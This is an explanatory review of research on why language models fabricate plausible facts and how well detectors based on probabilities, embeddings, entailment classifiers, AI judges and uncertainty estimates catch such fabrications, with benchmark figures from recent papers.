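error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and N is the number of examples. The result assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.

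Kalai and colleagues sum this up as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With perfect calibration, the formula gives these figures for s = 20%:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling error | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | None |
| 1 million | 12% | 8% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18% |

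The rule of thumb therefore becomes a guarantee only with a great deal of data. Its estimate can't be too low by much, however, because the same theorem shows that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated method keeps the error rate to about 20%.

Simulations support the relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The formula allows this because a larger δ lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

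An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version also defined a fact as a statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version avoids this by starting from a set of valid statements and a set of errors, which can be defined in any way.

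### Why the errors look right

In the invented sentence "Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926", the grammar follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. So does the general content, since physicists often lecture in cities. The choice of Bergen and 12 May follows no pattern. A model that has learned the patterns but not the fact will tend to produce a sentence of the right form with the wrong city or date. It will rarely add impossible details, because a sorting rule based on its probabilities would easily reject them.

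The theorem starts from a set of plausible statements, which excludes most nonsense by definition, so it does not prove by itself that absurd errors are rare. That prediction also depends on an observation about which statements are easy to sort. Models also make some mistakes that no literate adult would. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues blame such mistakes on a poor fit between model and task, since a language model processes tokens rather than letters.

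Specificity matters in the formula because it changes the number of possible wrong answers. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about 0.5%. A question about the season of birth has three wrong answers and two valid replies, so the ratio rises to 67% and the formula guarantees very little. A blind guess at the season would also be right about a quarter of the time. Models that lack a fact are therefore much more likely to be wrong when they give a precise answer. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often precise, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

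Rarity does not explain every fabrication. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues discuss invented academic references in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Published works tend to appear in many places, including authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Yet models have often fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This exception is important because a fake reference often combines real authors with a real journal, much as the Bergen sentence combines a real physicist with a real city.

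### Too many facts for the memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation that would apply even if no facts were missing. They imagine a model that has seen every true fact of some kind and may treat everything else as false. It only has to remember which statements it saw, but its memory is limited and the false statements vastly outnumber the true ones.

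They compare the model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are on a list. The filter saves space by occasionally accepting an item that isn't on the list. If it must recognise every true fact and may accept a share ε of the false ones, it needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per true fact.

Each person has 364 possible false birthdays. With 3.3 bits per person, the filter accepts one false date in ten, or about 36 per person. With 10 bits it accepts one in a thousand, or roughly one for every three people. Reducing that to one for every 100 people takes about 15 bits. Removing the last few errors therefore takes a lot of memory, and a training process that rewards average performance does little to encourage using memory this way.

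Guo and Li prove that the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give all the true facts high confidence, most false statements none, and the remaining false statements exactly the same confidence as the true ones. Under log-loss, the standard measure of error in training, this works better than becoming vague about everything or forgetting some facts and keeping the rest. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger ones that they fine-tuned on made-up identification numbers and real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books).

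In that ideal case, the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the false dates it accepts from the true ones. Letting the model abstain below some level of confidence doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold strict enough to reject more false facts also rejects more true ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) similarly finds that when the information stored per fact is limited, a model can't keep recalling a fixed share of true facts while its rate of false acceptances falls to zero.

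This account fits fabricated references better than the birthday argument does, since a fact can appear many times in the training text and still have to share the model's limited memory with millions of others. It is idealised, though, because real facts are not random strings, and a model can sometimes infer a physicist's location from where he worked. Guo and Li add that giving a model access to outside documents should help, because the facts no longer have to fit in its memory.

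### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this goal. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know".

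"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a "fair" reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6, while an unhelpful "I don't know" might score 3 or 4.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score is:

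p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6, so abstaining is better. One that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of +0.6.

The 2026 paper shows how much scoring can matter. It compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the question included a note that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

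Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on larger models, having each one answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it.

*Paper close reading*, a blog post from April 2026, raises some doubts about the argument, pointing out that the people and programs that grade answers during training can be fooled. They may reward a convincing falsehood even when the model could have given the right answer, in which case the problem is not the model's uncertainty. This objection seems especially relevant to plausible fabrications. If graders resemble the readers Nahar and colleagues tested, who accepted subtle fabrications more often than gross ones, training will remove absurd falsehoods more thoroughly than believable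 ones.

The post's author also asks why leading models have come to hallucinate less while their scores on ordinary tests kept rising. That trend counts against the strong claim that accuracy tests determine how much a model guesses. It is compatible with the weaker claim that such tests slow the progress made through other techniques. The post's author covered only the paper's abstract and introduction, and said the rest might answer these points.

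The author also repeated one of the paper's tests. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. In the 2026 repeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they did not know. DeepSeek's default model again gave wrong dates three times in a row, but it stopped when the prompt explicitly included "I don't know" as an option. The new wording added no information about Kalai, so the wrong dates can't have come from missing knowledge alone.

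### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

The statistical arguments treat the model as a black box. Other researchers have studied its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads or writes text. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations.

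In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, some directions were active when the model could recall facts about something named in the text, and others were active when it could not. The same directions worked for sports players, films, songs and cities, so they seem to track familiarity regardless of subject.

Ferrando and colleagues then added these directions to the activations of the chat version of the model. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse to answer questions about familiar names, while adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The experiment shows that the directions help cause refusals and don't just accompany them.

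The "unknown" direction works partly by disrupting some attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. These heads normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions affected refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

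Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, a question activates features that lead the model to say it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the refusal.

One example compares the basketball player Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When someone asks which sport Batkin plays, the model gives its default reply, that it does not know, because the name activates nothing strong enough to suppress that reply. Jordan's familiar name does suppress it, and a separate route through the model supplies the answer "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

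The model refuses and recalls facts through separate routes, so a name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the fact is missing. Anthropic's researchers think this happened when they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write.

The same thing could happen with a question about where Niels Bohr lectured on 12 May 1926. His name is very familiar, so the model's tendency to refuse would be weak. It would then generate a likely place for a lecture by Bohr, whether or not it had any record of one that day. The model would be more likely to refuse the same question about an obscure physicist. If this is right, a famous name makes a fabrication more likely, as well as easier to believe.

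*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a follow-up experiment in which the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the model's recognition of the name still worked, even though the fact was wrong. A model can therefore recognize a name and still make a false claim about it.

Some models may contain a better signal of when to abstain than the one they use. *Abstention geometry* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, internally represents whether a question has an answer, but finds that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues also found patterns that helped predict wrong answers. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on such signals to detect false statements.

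The experiments on familiarity mostly test one name at a time, but an invented event often joins several. In the Bergen sentence, the model may know a lot about both Bohr and Bergen but lack any fact connecting them. Two familiar names might suppress a refusal more strongly than one, or an unusual pairing might restore it. Neither possibility appears to have been tested directly.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with one real name in an invented setting. Mary Mallon, known as "Typhoid Mary", was a cook who spread typhoid in New York and spent decades in quarantine. In *Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, adding her name to a medical scenario moved isolation to the top of Llama 3.1's list of public health measures, whatever the laboratory results were. Her name's effect on yes-or-no answers depended on how well the scenario fitted her history. This suggests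 that a real name can shift the rest of an answer towards what the model associates with it, but the author regards the finding as preliminary.

### Invented names

If an unfamiliar name normally triggers a refusal, models should usually refuse to describe things with invented names. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tested this on 13 models from 2024. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal. Others were wholly generated, such as JetPrintIMIO, supposedly a printer brand. The researchers asked each model to describe the thing and counted how often it accepted the name as real and made up a description.

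The researchers generated new questions for each evaluation so that no model could have seen the answers in training. In a separate task, they wrote 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen, and recorded how often the models refused to answer. This second task identifies models that refuse every question, which would otherwise score perfectly on invented names.

| Model | Made up facts about invented names | Refused answerable questions |
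|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% |

Caution explains only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet refused the same share of answerable questions, but Claude accepted over five times as many invented names. Size doesn't fully explain the difference either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 accepted 13% of the invented names, compared with 24% for the 70-billion version, but the smaller model also refused 83% of the answerable questions.

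If Anthropic's account is right, the recombined names should lead to more fabrication, since their familiar parts might suppress a refusal. These overall rates combine both kinds of name, so they can't show whether this happens. They also concern things that don't exist, whereas a question about an invented lecture by Bohr contains only real names, which gives the model even less reason to refuse. GPT-4o may therefore have described such a lecture more often than its 42% rate suggests, but no figure in HalluLens measures that directly.

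### How often newer models guess

The *Nature* paper gives comparable figures for four more recent models, which Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in February 2026. The percentages below are derived from the published scores. The last column shows how often each model gave a wrong answer rather than declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when not correct |
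|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors overall because it answered the most questions correctly, but it almost never declined when it didn't have the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half the time. Gemini is the better choice for questions about well-documented facts, but the last column matters more for questions about events that may never have happened. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

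The models also adjusted too little when the penalty for wrong answers rose. Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, showed a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Live in the Future reported that the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, and gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest. That implies it answered about 38% of all the questions incorrectly and admitted ignorance on only about 5%. Kalai and colleagues argue that such an outcome is avoidable because a developer could train the model to abstain more often, whereas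 Live in the Future called it "structurally inevitable".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, so the rates describe the first half of 2026 better than the second. The tests also appear to measure answers from memory, without web search. Search should help most with facts that are rare in the training text but easy to find online, such as the title of Kalai's dissertation, which three chatbots got wrong without searching the web.

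Search is less certain to help with an event that never happened, because there may be no page showing that it didn't happen. Search did stop the Holmen story, but OpenAI expects that some questions will remain unanswerable however well a model can search. A search for Bohr's supposed lecture in Bergen might return his biography, a history of the city's museum and nothing about 12 May, and the model would still have to guess or answer "I don't know".

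## Can a false event be recognised from the text alone?

A company that runs a chatbot may want a cheap program that reads each answer once and flags false statements without looking anything up. The program could rely only on the wording and what it learned in training. A language model already computes a probability for every word, so the simplest check would flag improbable sentences. Whether this works depends on how closely the probabilities match what happens in the world.

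### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Event knowledge in large language models* with pairs of short sentences that differed as little as possible, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They combined the probabilities of all the words in each sentence into a single score. A model got a pair right if the plausible sentence scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

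They tested five base models, from BERT (2018) to MPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023 that they added in a revision. For comparison, people rated each sentence on a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored the average ratings in the same way.

| Plausible sentence | Altered sentence | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–98% | 100% |
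| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 86–93% | 99% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal. | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 79–89% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 74–84% | 95% |

The models did almost as well as people at separating possible events from impossible ones, but clearly worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The human score of 100% in the first row is partly a result of the study's design, because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who didn't rate the possible sentences at least a point higher on average than the impossible ones. The human figures also combine many ratings per sentence, so a single reader would probably do worse.

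Impossible events may be easier to recognise than unlikely ones because they break a rule about language as well as a rule about the world. The verb "buy" needs a living buyer, and a model can learn that from the words that usually come before it. There is no such rule against a sentence in which a boy tutors a nanny. People also write more about unusual events than about routine ones, which may raise the probability of unlikely events in a model trained on their writing. Larger models did better on the nanny pairs, but even MPT did much worse than people.

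These tests also make detection look easier than it is, because they pair each false sentence with a true-sounding one, whereas a real detector has to judge a sentence by itself. When Kauf and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the possible and impossible sentences differed by 0.78 on average, but the models' scores differed by only 0.19. For the likely and unlikely sentences, the difference was 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models. Common words raised most of the models' scores and longer sentences lowered them, whether or not the event made sense. Replacing "teacher", "bought" and "laptop" with "instructor", "purchased" and "computer" could therefore change a sentence's score considerably without changing the event.

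### Words that suit the topic

Later work shows that even the strong result on impossible events depends on the choice of words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and on versions with a different last word. In this example, the replacements were "patient", "guest", "medication" and "stamp". Of these, only a patient or a guest could conceivably discover a cure, and only "patient" and "medication" suit the topic of disease.

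The table shows how often two of the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, across 154 pairs of each kind.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% |

In the last row, the impossible sentence usually won because its final word suited the topic. None of the 35 models did better than chance on this comparison, and a smaller test in Mandarin gave the same result. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, the model with 12 billion parameters scored 29% and the one with 14 million scored 30%.

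This suggests that entity-grounded fabrications may be hard to detect, because they consist almost entirely of words that suit the topic. "Bohr", "lectured" and "quantum theory" often appear together in a model's training text, which raises the probability of a sentence about such a lecture whether or not it took place.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, dispute the conclusion that models can't tell the impossible from the unlikely. They examined a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. They took many pairs of similar sentences, one describing a probable event and the other an impossible one. They recorded the activations at each sentence's full stop, subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the probable one's, and averaged the differences. The average is a direction in activation space, and the further a new sentence lies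 along it, the more probable its event should be. They repeated the procedure for other pairs of categories, such as improbable and impossible.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the word probabilities did, and sometimes much better. They kept their advantage when the impossible word suited the topic and the possible one didn't. Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The figures below come from Gemma 2 9B, the model that scored 17% in the table above.

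| Someone is about to stay awake for ... | Predicted from activations | Predicted from word probabilities | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The two papers are compatible, because a model can contain a fairly good measure of plausibility while its word probabilities mix that measure with topic, word frequency and length. Better access to the model could therefore make absurd falsehoods easier to detect, but it would help much less with a plausible event that didn't happen.

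### The limits of plausibility

Kauf and colleagues included 134 control pairs in which both sentences were plausible, such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and "The quarterback kissed the cheerleader". People and models correctly gave the two sentences similar scores. But if only one of those kisses took place, even a perfect judge of plausibility could not use plausibility to tell which sentence was true.

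The cost to a detector is easy to calculate. Suppose it ranks statements by plausibility and never makes a mistake about how plausible they are. A share *a* of the false statements are absurd, and the rest are just as plausible as the true ones. The detector ranks every absurd statement correctly against every true one, and does no better than a coin toss on the others:

AUROC = a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.5

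The detector scores 0.95 if nine in ten of the false statements are absurd, 0.75 if half are, and 0.5 if none are. The same detector could therefore look excellent or useless depending on which false statements the testers chose.

The formula may even overestimate a detector's score, because true events are often stranger than a model's guesses. In October 1943, Niels Bohr flew from Sweden to Britain in the bomb bay of a Mosquito aircraft and passed out from lack of oxygen. This real event sounds less likely than the invented lecture in Bergen. A model that lacks a fact tends to fill the gap with something typical, so its fabrications may be more plausible on average than the truth. If so, a detector that flags implausible statements would score below 0.5.

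Specificity causes a different problem for a detector that uses word probabilities. Suppose that after "Niels Bohr lectured", a model gives "to talking whales" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and "in Bergen" a probability of 1 in 50. If it then gives "on 12 May 1926" a probability of 1 in 10,000, the continuation "in Bergen on 12 May 1926" has a probability of 1 in 500,000. The detector would rate the dated lecture as more likely to be false than the lecture to whales. A date would lower the probability of a true sentence in the same way, so the detector would flag true sentences along with false ones.

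Details can expose a fabrication when they conflict with each other. If the fabrication said "Sunday 12 May 1926", a program with a calendar could reject it, because that day was a Wednesday. A model that chose the weekday at random would get it wrong six times out of seven. A longer story gives a checker more dates, ages and distances to compare. But a fabrication passes this test if its details agree, or if it leaves out the weekday.

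A detector can also do better than judging plausibility alone if it has learned the particular facts. A program that had learned Bohr's diary for May 1926 could reject the Bergen lecture without a search. But it would be relying on details of Bohr's movements rather than on what physicists usually do. The model that wrote the false sentence presumably lacked these details, and another model may lack them too.

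### Measuring the distance between texts

Some detectors compare the positions that a sentence encoder gives to whole texts, rather than adding up word probabilities. Marín's classification of hallucinations does this. Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of related texts, adjusting it to place the two texts in a pair close together and unrelated texts far apart. This training doesn't reward the encoder for separating true statements from false ones.

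The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two positions as seen from the centre of the space:

similarity = cos θ

Two texts in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Suppose the question "What is the capital of Australia?" lies 40 degrees from "Canberra" and 38 degrees from "Sydney". The similarities are 0.77 and 0.79, so a detector that trusts the closer answer would choose Sydney. (The angles are invented.)

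Marín used three sets of false answers to test how often a question lies closer to its true answer than to a false one. The first set came from a random sample of 500 pairs in HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote on request. For the second, a person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, making up whatever they didn't know. For the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same 212 questions.

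| Sentence encoder | HaluEval | Made up by a person | Written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97% | 78% | 76% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 97% | 72% | 73% |
| gte-small | 88% | 69% | 74% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so cosine similarity worked very well on HaluEval but only moderately on the other two sets. The test was also easier than real use, because the program was given both the true and the false answer, while a user sees only one.

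The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake. One false answer described the SQL command GROUP BY, which gathers database rows that share a value, as splitting a query between several machines. It kept the form and vocabulary of a correct technical answer. Another, to a question about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, explained how to correct the folding of proteins. It used words from a neighbouring field, which moved it away from the correct answer. The rate was 57% on subjects where answers follow a fixed template, as in the SQL case, and 88% on subjects that call for an explanation of how something works.

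The Bergen sentence seems closer to the first kind, because "Bohr lectured in [city] on [date]" is a template, and replacing one city with another hardly changes the rest of the sentence. But Marín's set offers little direct evidence about invented events, since only 14 of its 212 questions concerned history, while more than half concerned Python, finance or medicine.

*ReFACT*, the test set of scientific errors, reports the same weakness in BERTScore, a related measure that compares two texts through the positions of their words. The researchers asked language models to correct errors in scientific answers and wanted to grade the corrections automatically. BERTScore often scored incorrect corrections above 0.85, so they required an exact match instead.

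Marín argues that no detector of this type can separate a false answer from a true one that shares its vocabulary, names and structure. This is a hypothesis without a general proof, and the evidence for it is limited. It comes from a single author and from fabrications written by one English speaker, and each detection rate on the 212 pairs could be off by about six percentage points. The encoders were also small, and a larger one might place "Canberra" closer to the question simply because the fact appeared more often in its training data.

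### Checking whether an answer follows

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing a cello" supports "A woman is playing an instrument" and contradicts "Nobody is playing music". Developers train these classifiers on many pairs of texts that people have labelled.

Marín gave one such classifier each question and answer, with no source document. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 on HaluEval, but only 0.54 on the 212 answers that a person had made up, which is barely better than guessing. When it compared the true and made-up answers to each question, it chose correctly 57.5% of the time.

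The poor result is unsurprising because a question contains few claims and so rules out few answers. "Bergen" and "Copenhagen" are equally compatible with "Where did Niels Bohr lecture on 12 May 1926?" The classifier is better suited to comparing an answer with a document that contains the facts, but the task then becomes a check against sources.

The same classifier scored only 0.31 on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and cosine similarity also did badly, at 0.37. The false answers tended to be short and direct, while the true ones were longer and more cautious. If someone asks what happens when you swallow chewing gum, "It stays in your stomach for seven years" sounds more like an answer than a careful explanation that nothing much happens.

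Reversing the classifier's ranking would raise its AUROC on the misconceptions from 0.31 to 0.69, but lower it on HaluEval from 0.75 to 0.25. A user doesn't know in advance which kind of falsehood an answer contains, so they can't tell which ranking to use.

### Asking another language model

A developer can also ask a language model whether a statement is true, instead of measuring distances. This approach, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", is popular because the model can use everything it has learned and needs no special training. However, *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that asking a model directly about plausibility gave inconsistent and often poor results, while the simpler method of using the model's word probabilities was more reliable.

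*ReFACT* tested judges on longer and subtler material. The researchers took highly rated answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had Google's Gemma 2 alter one claim in each. In 527 answers, it reversed the claim, for example by changing "there's a very small chance" to "there's no chance". In the other 474, it replaced one term with another, such as DNA with RNA. Human annotators kept only the alterations that were coherent and false, and rejected more than 40% of one batch.

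The researchers measured the judges by accuracy and by F1, a score that combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a judge reads 100 true and 100 false answers and flags 90 as false, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.63. F1 can be misleadingly high, since a judge that flagged all 200 answers would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 is best read alongside accuracy, which would be only 50% for the judge that flagged every answer.

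The judges first assessed single answers. They then saw the original and altered answers together and had to say which contained the error. The table shows the results for four of the nine models.

| Judge | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, two answers | F1, one answer | F1, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
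| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Even the best judge in the table was wrong about 29% of single answers. Seeing both answers usually made the judges worse. F1 fell for eight of the nine models, and accuracy fell for six. Gemma 3 12B was among the exceptions, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

A second answer should not make the task harder. A judge could assess each answer separately, choose the one it flagged, and toss a coin if it flagged both or neither. If it flags a share *r* of altered answers and a share *f* of original ones, its chance of choosing correctly is:

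(1 + r − f) ÷ 2

If GPT-4o had judged each answer separately, it would have been right about 67% of the time instead of 60%, which is exactly its accuracy on single answers when half of them are false. The shortfall must therefore come from how the model compares two texts, not from a lack of knowledge about the science. *ReFACT* suggests that the judges relied on surface features such as how coherent each answer seemed. Separate verdicts would have been safer for anyone using these models as judges.

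The judges also had trouble finding an error they knew was there. GPT-4o marked the right passage in 66% of the answers with a reversed claim, but in only 47% of those with a replaced term. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 69% and 13%. Most of the wrong guesses were unrelated to the error, and often marked a technical term or a name elsewhere in the answer. Asking the judges to reason step by step, with worked examples, didn't improve their verdicts on single answers, and Gemma 3 27B's score dropped from 0.71 to 0.64.

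The replaced terms resemble entity-grounded fabrications more closely because they substitute one real thing for another, so the low scores for finding them are discouraging. However, they are errors about general science. A model can learn from thousands of texts that cells copy their DNA when they divide, while very few texts record where Bohr was on an ordinary Wednesday in 1926.

Several things limit what the scores show. When three annotators checked the same sample, they agreed on only about 73% of the alterations, so some labels may be wrong and even a perfect judge might not reach 100%. The set also contains no absurd errors for comparison. The most important limit is the age of the models used as judges. *ReFACT* appeared at a conference in March 2026, but the newest models it tested date from early 2025. Current models have more scientific knowledge and would probably catch more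 of the altered claims. They might not catch more invented events, because they may still have no record of Bohr's movements.

### Detecting the request instead of the falsehood

To build a large benchmark cheaply, researchers often ask a language model to write false answers. Those answers may differ from true ones in ways unrelated to truth. For example, a model told to lie might write more emphatically or stray further from the question. A detector could learn those differences and score well on the benchmark, but fail on errors that models make without being told to.

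Marín gives this as the main reason why cosine similarity did so much better on HaluEval than on the answers a person made up. The false answers in HaluEval were unusually far from the true ones. With one encoder, the average similarity between true and false answers was 0.11 in HaluEval and 0.72 when a person made up the false ones. A program could separate answers that far apart without any evidence of which are true.

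The answers written by Claude are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Claude also wrote falsehoods on request, yet the encoders caught 73% to 76% of them, about the same share as for the human inventions. Claude's false answers even lay closer to the true ones than the person's did. So writing falsehoods on request doesn't always leave an obvious trace. The model, the instructions and the choice of questions must matter too, and HaluEval differed from the other two sets in all three. Marín also kept the true and made-up answers similar in length, which a random sample from HaluEval doesn't ensure.

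The problem also arises when people write the falsehoods, as they did for TruthfulQA. A simple classifier trained on the positions of TruthfulQA's answers reached an AUROC of 0.73, but it had apparently learned that the true answers were longer and more hedged. If a user applied it to a chatbot's output, it would measure caution, and a confident true statement would look suspicious.

*ReFACT* avoids much of this because its true and false answers are identical except for one claim. They have nearly the same length and tone, so they differ mostly in fact. The judges' low scores are therefore more informative than a high score on HaluEval would be, although a clumsy replacement could still reveal the alteration. A comparable test for invented events would pair real lectures by Bohr with false ones that had equally precise dates and equally likely cities.

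Researchers can also test detectors on errors that models made without being told to lie. Marín did this with a method that needs a set of verified answers. It averages the directions from the questions to these answers, and treats a new answer as suspect if it lies in a different direction from its question. On 900 claims that specialists had checked, this method scored about 0.70, while the entailment classifier scored 0.45.

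The order reversed on a set of biographies written by GPT-3, where the new method scored 0.13 lower than the classifier. The annotators of that set had counted any incorrect detail as a serious error, even if it fitted the rest of the biography. The result rests on only 102 sentences and is far from conclusive, but a biography with a wrong date or place resembles the Bergen lecture much more than a mistaken account of gene editing does.

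## Do uncertainty estimates flag invented events?

A model with no record of a fact still computes a probability for every possible answer, and often none stands out. If asked when Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen in 1926, it might answer "12 May" on one try and "3 June" on the next. Uncertainty estimates turn this variation into a score. They need no outside source and don't depend on how ordinary a sentence looks, so a date that fits Bohr's life can still get a high uncertainty score if it is one of a dozen the model might have produced.

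### Token probabilities and direct questions

The estimate that needs the least extra computation reuses the probabilities that the model computed while writing. Researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, because multiplying the probabilities would penalise long answers. Suppose the model answers "12 May", with a probability of 0.2 for "12" and 0.9 for "May". The average corresponds to a typical probability of 0.42 per token. If the model writes a full sentence instead, with five more tokens at 0.9 each, the predictable words raise the figure to 0.73, although the date is no more certain.

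Wording also affects the score. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, point out that "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." state the same fact but receive different scores. A low score may reflect only the number of ways to phrase the answer, not uncertainty about the fact.

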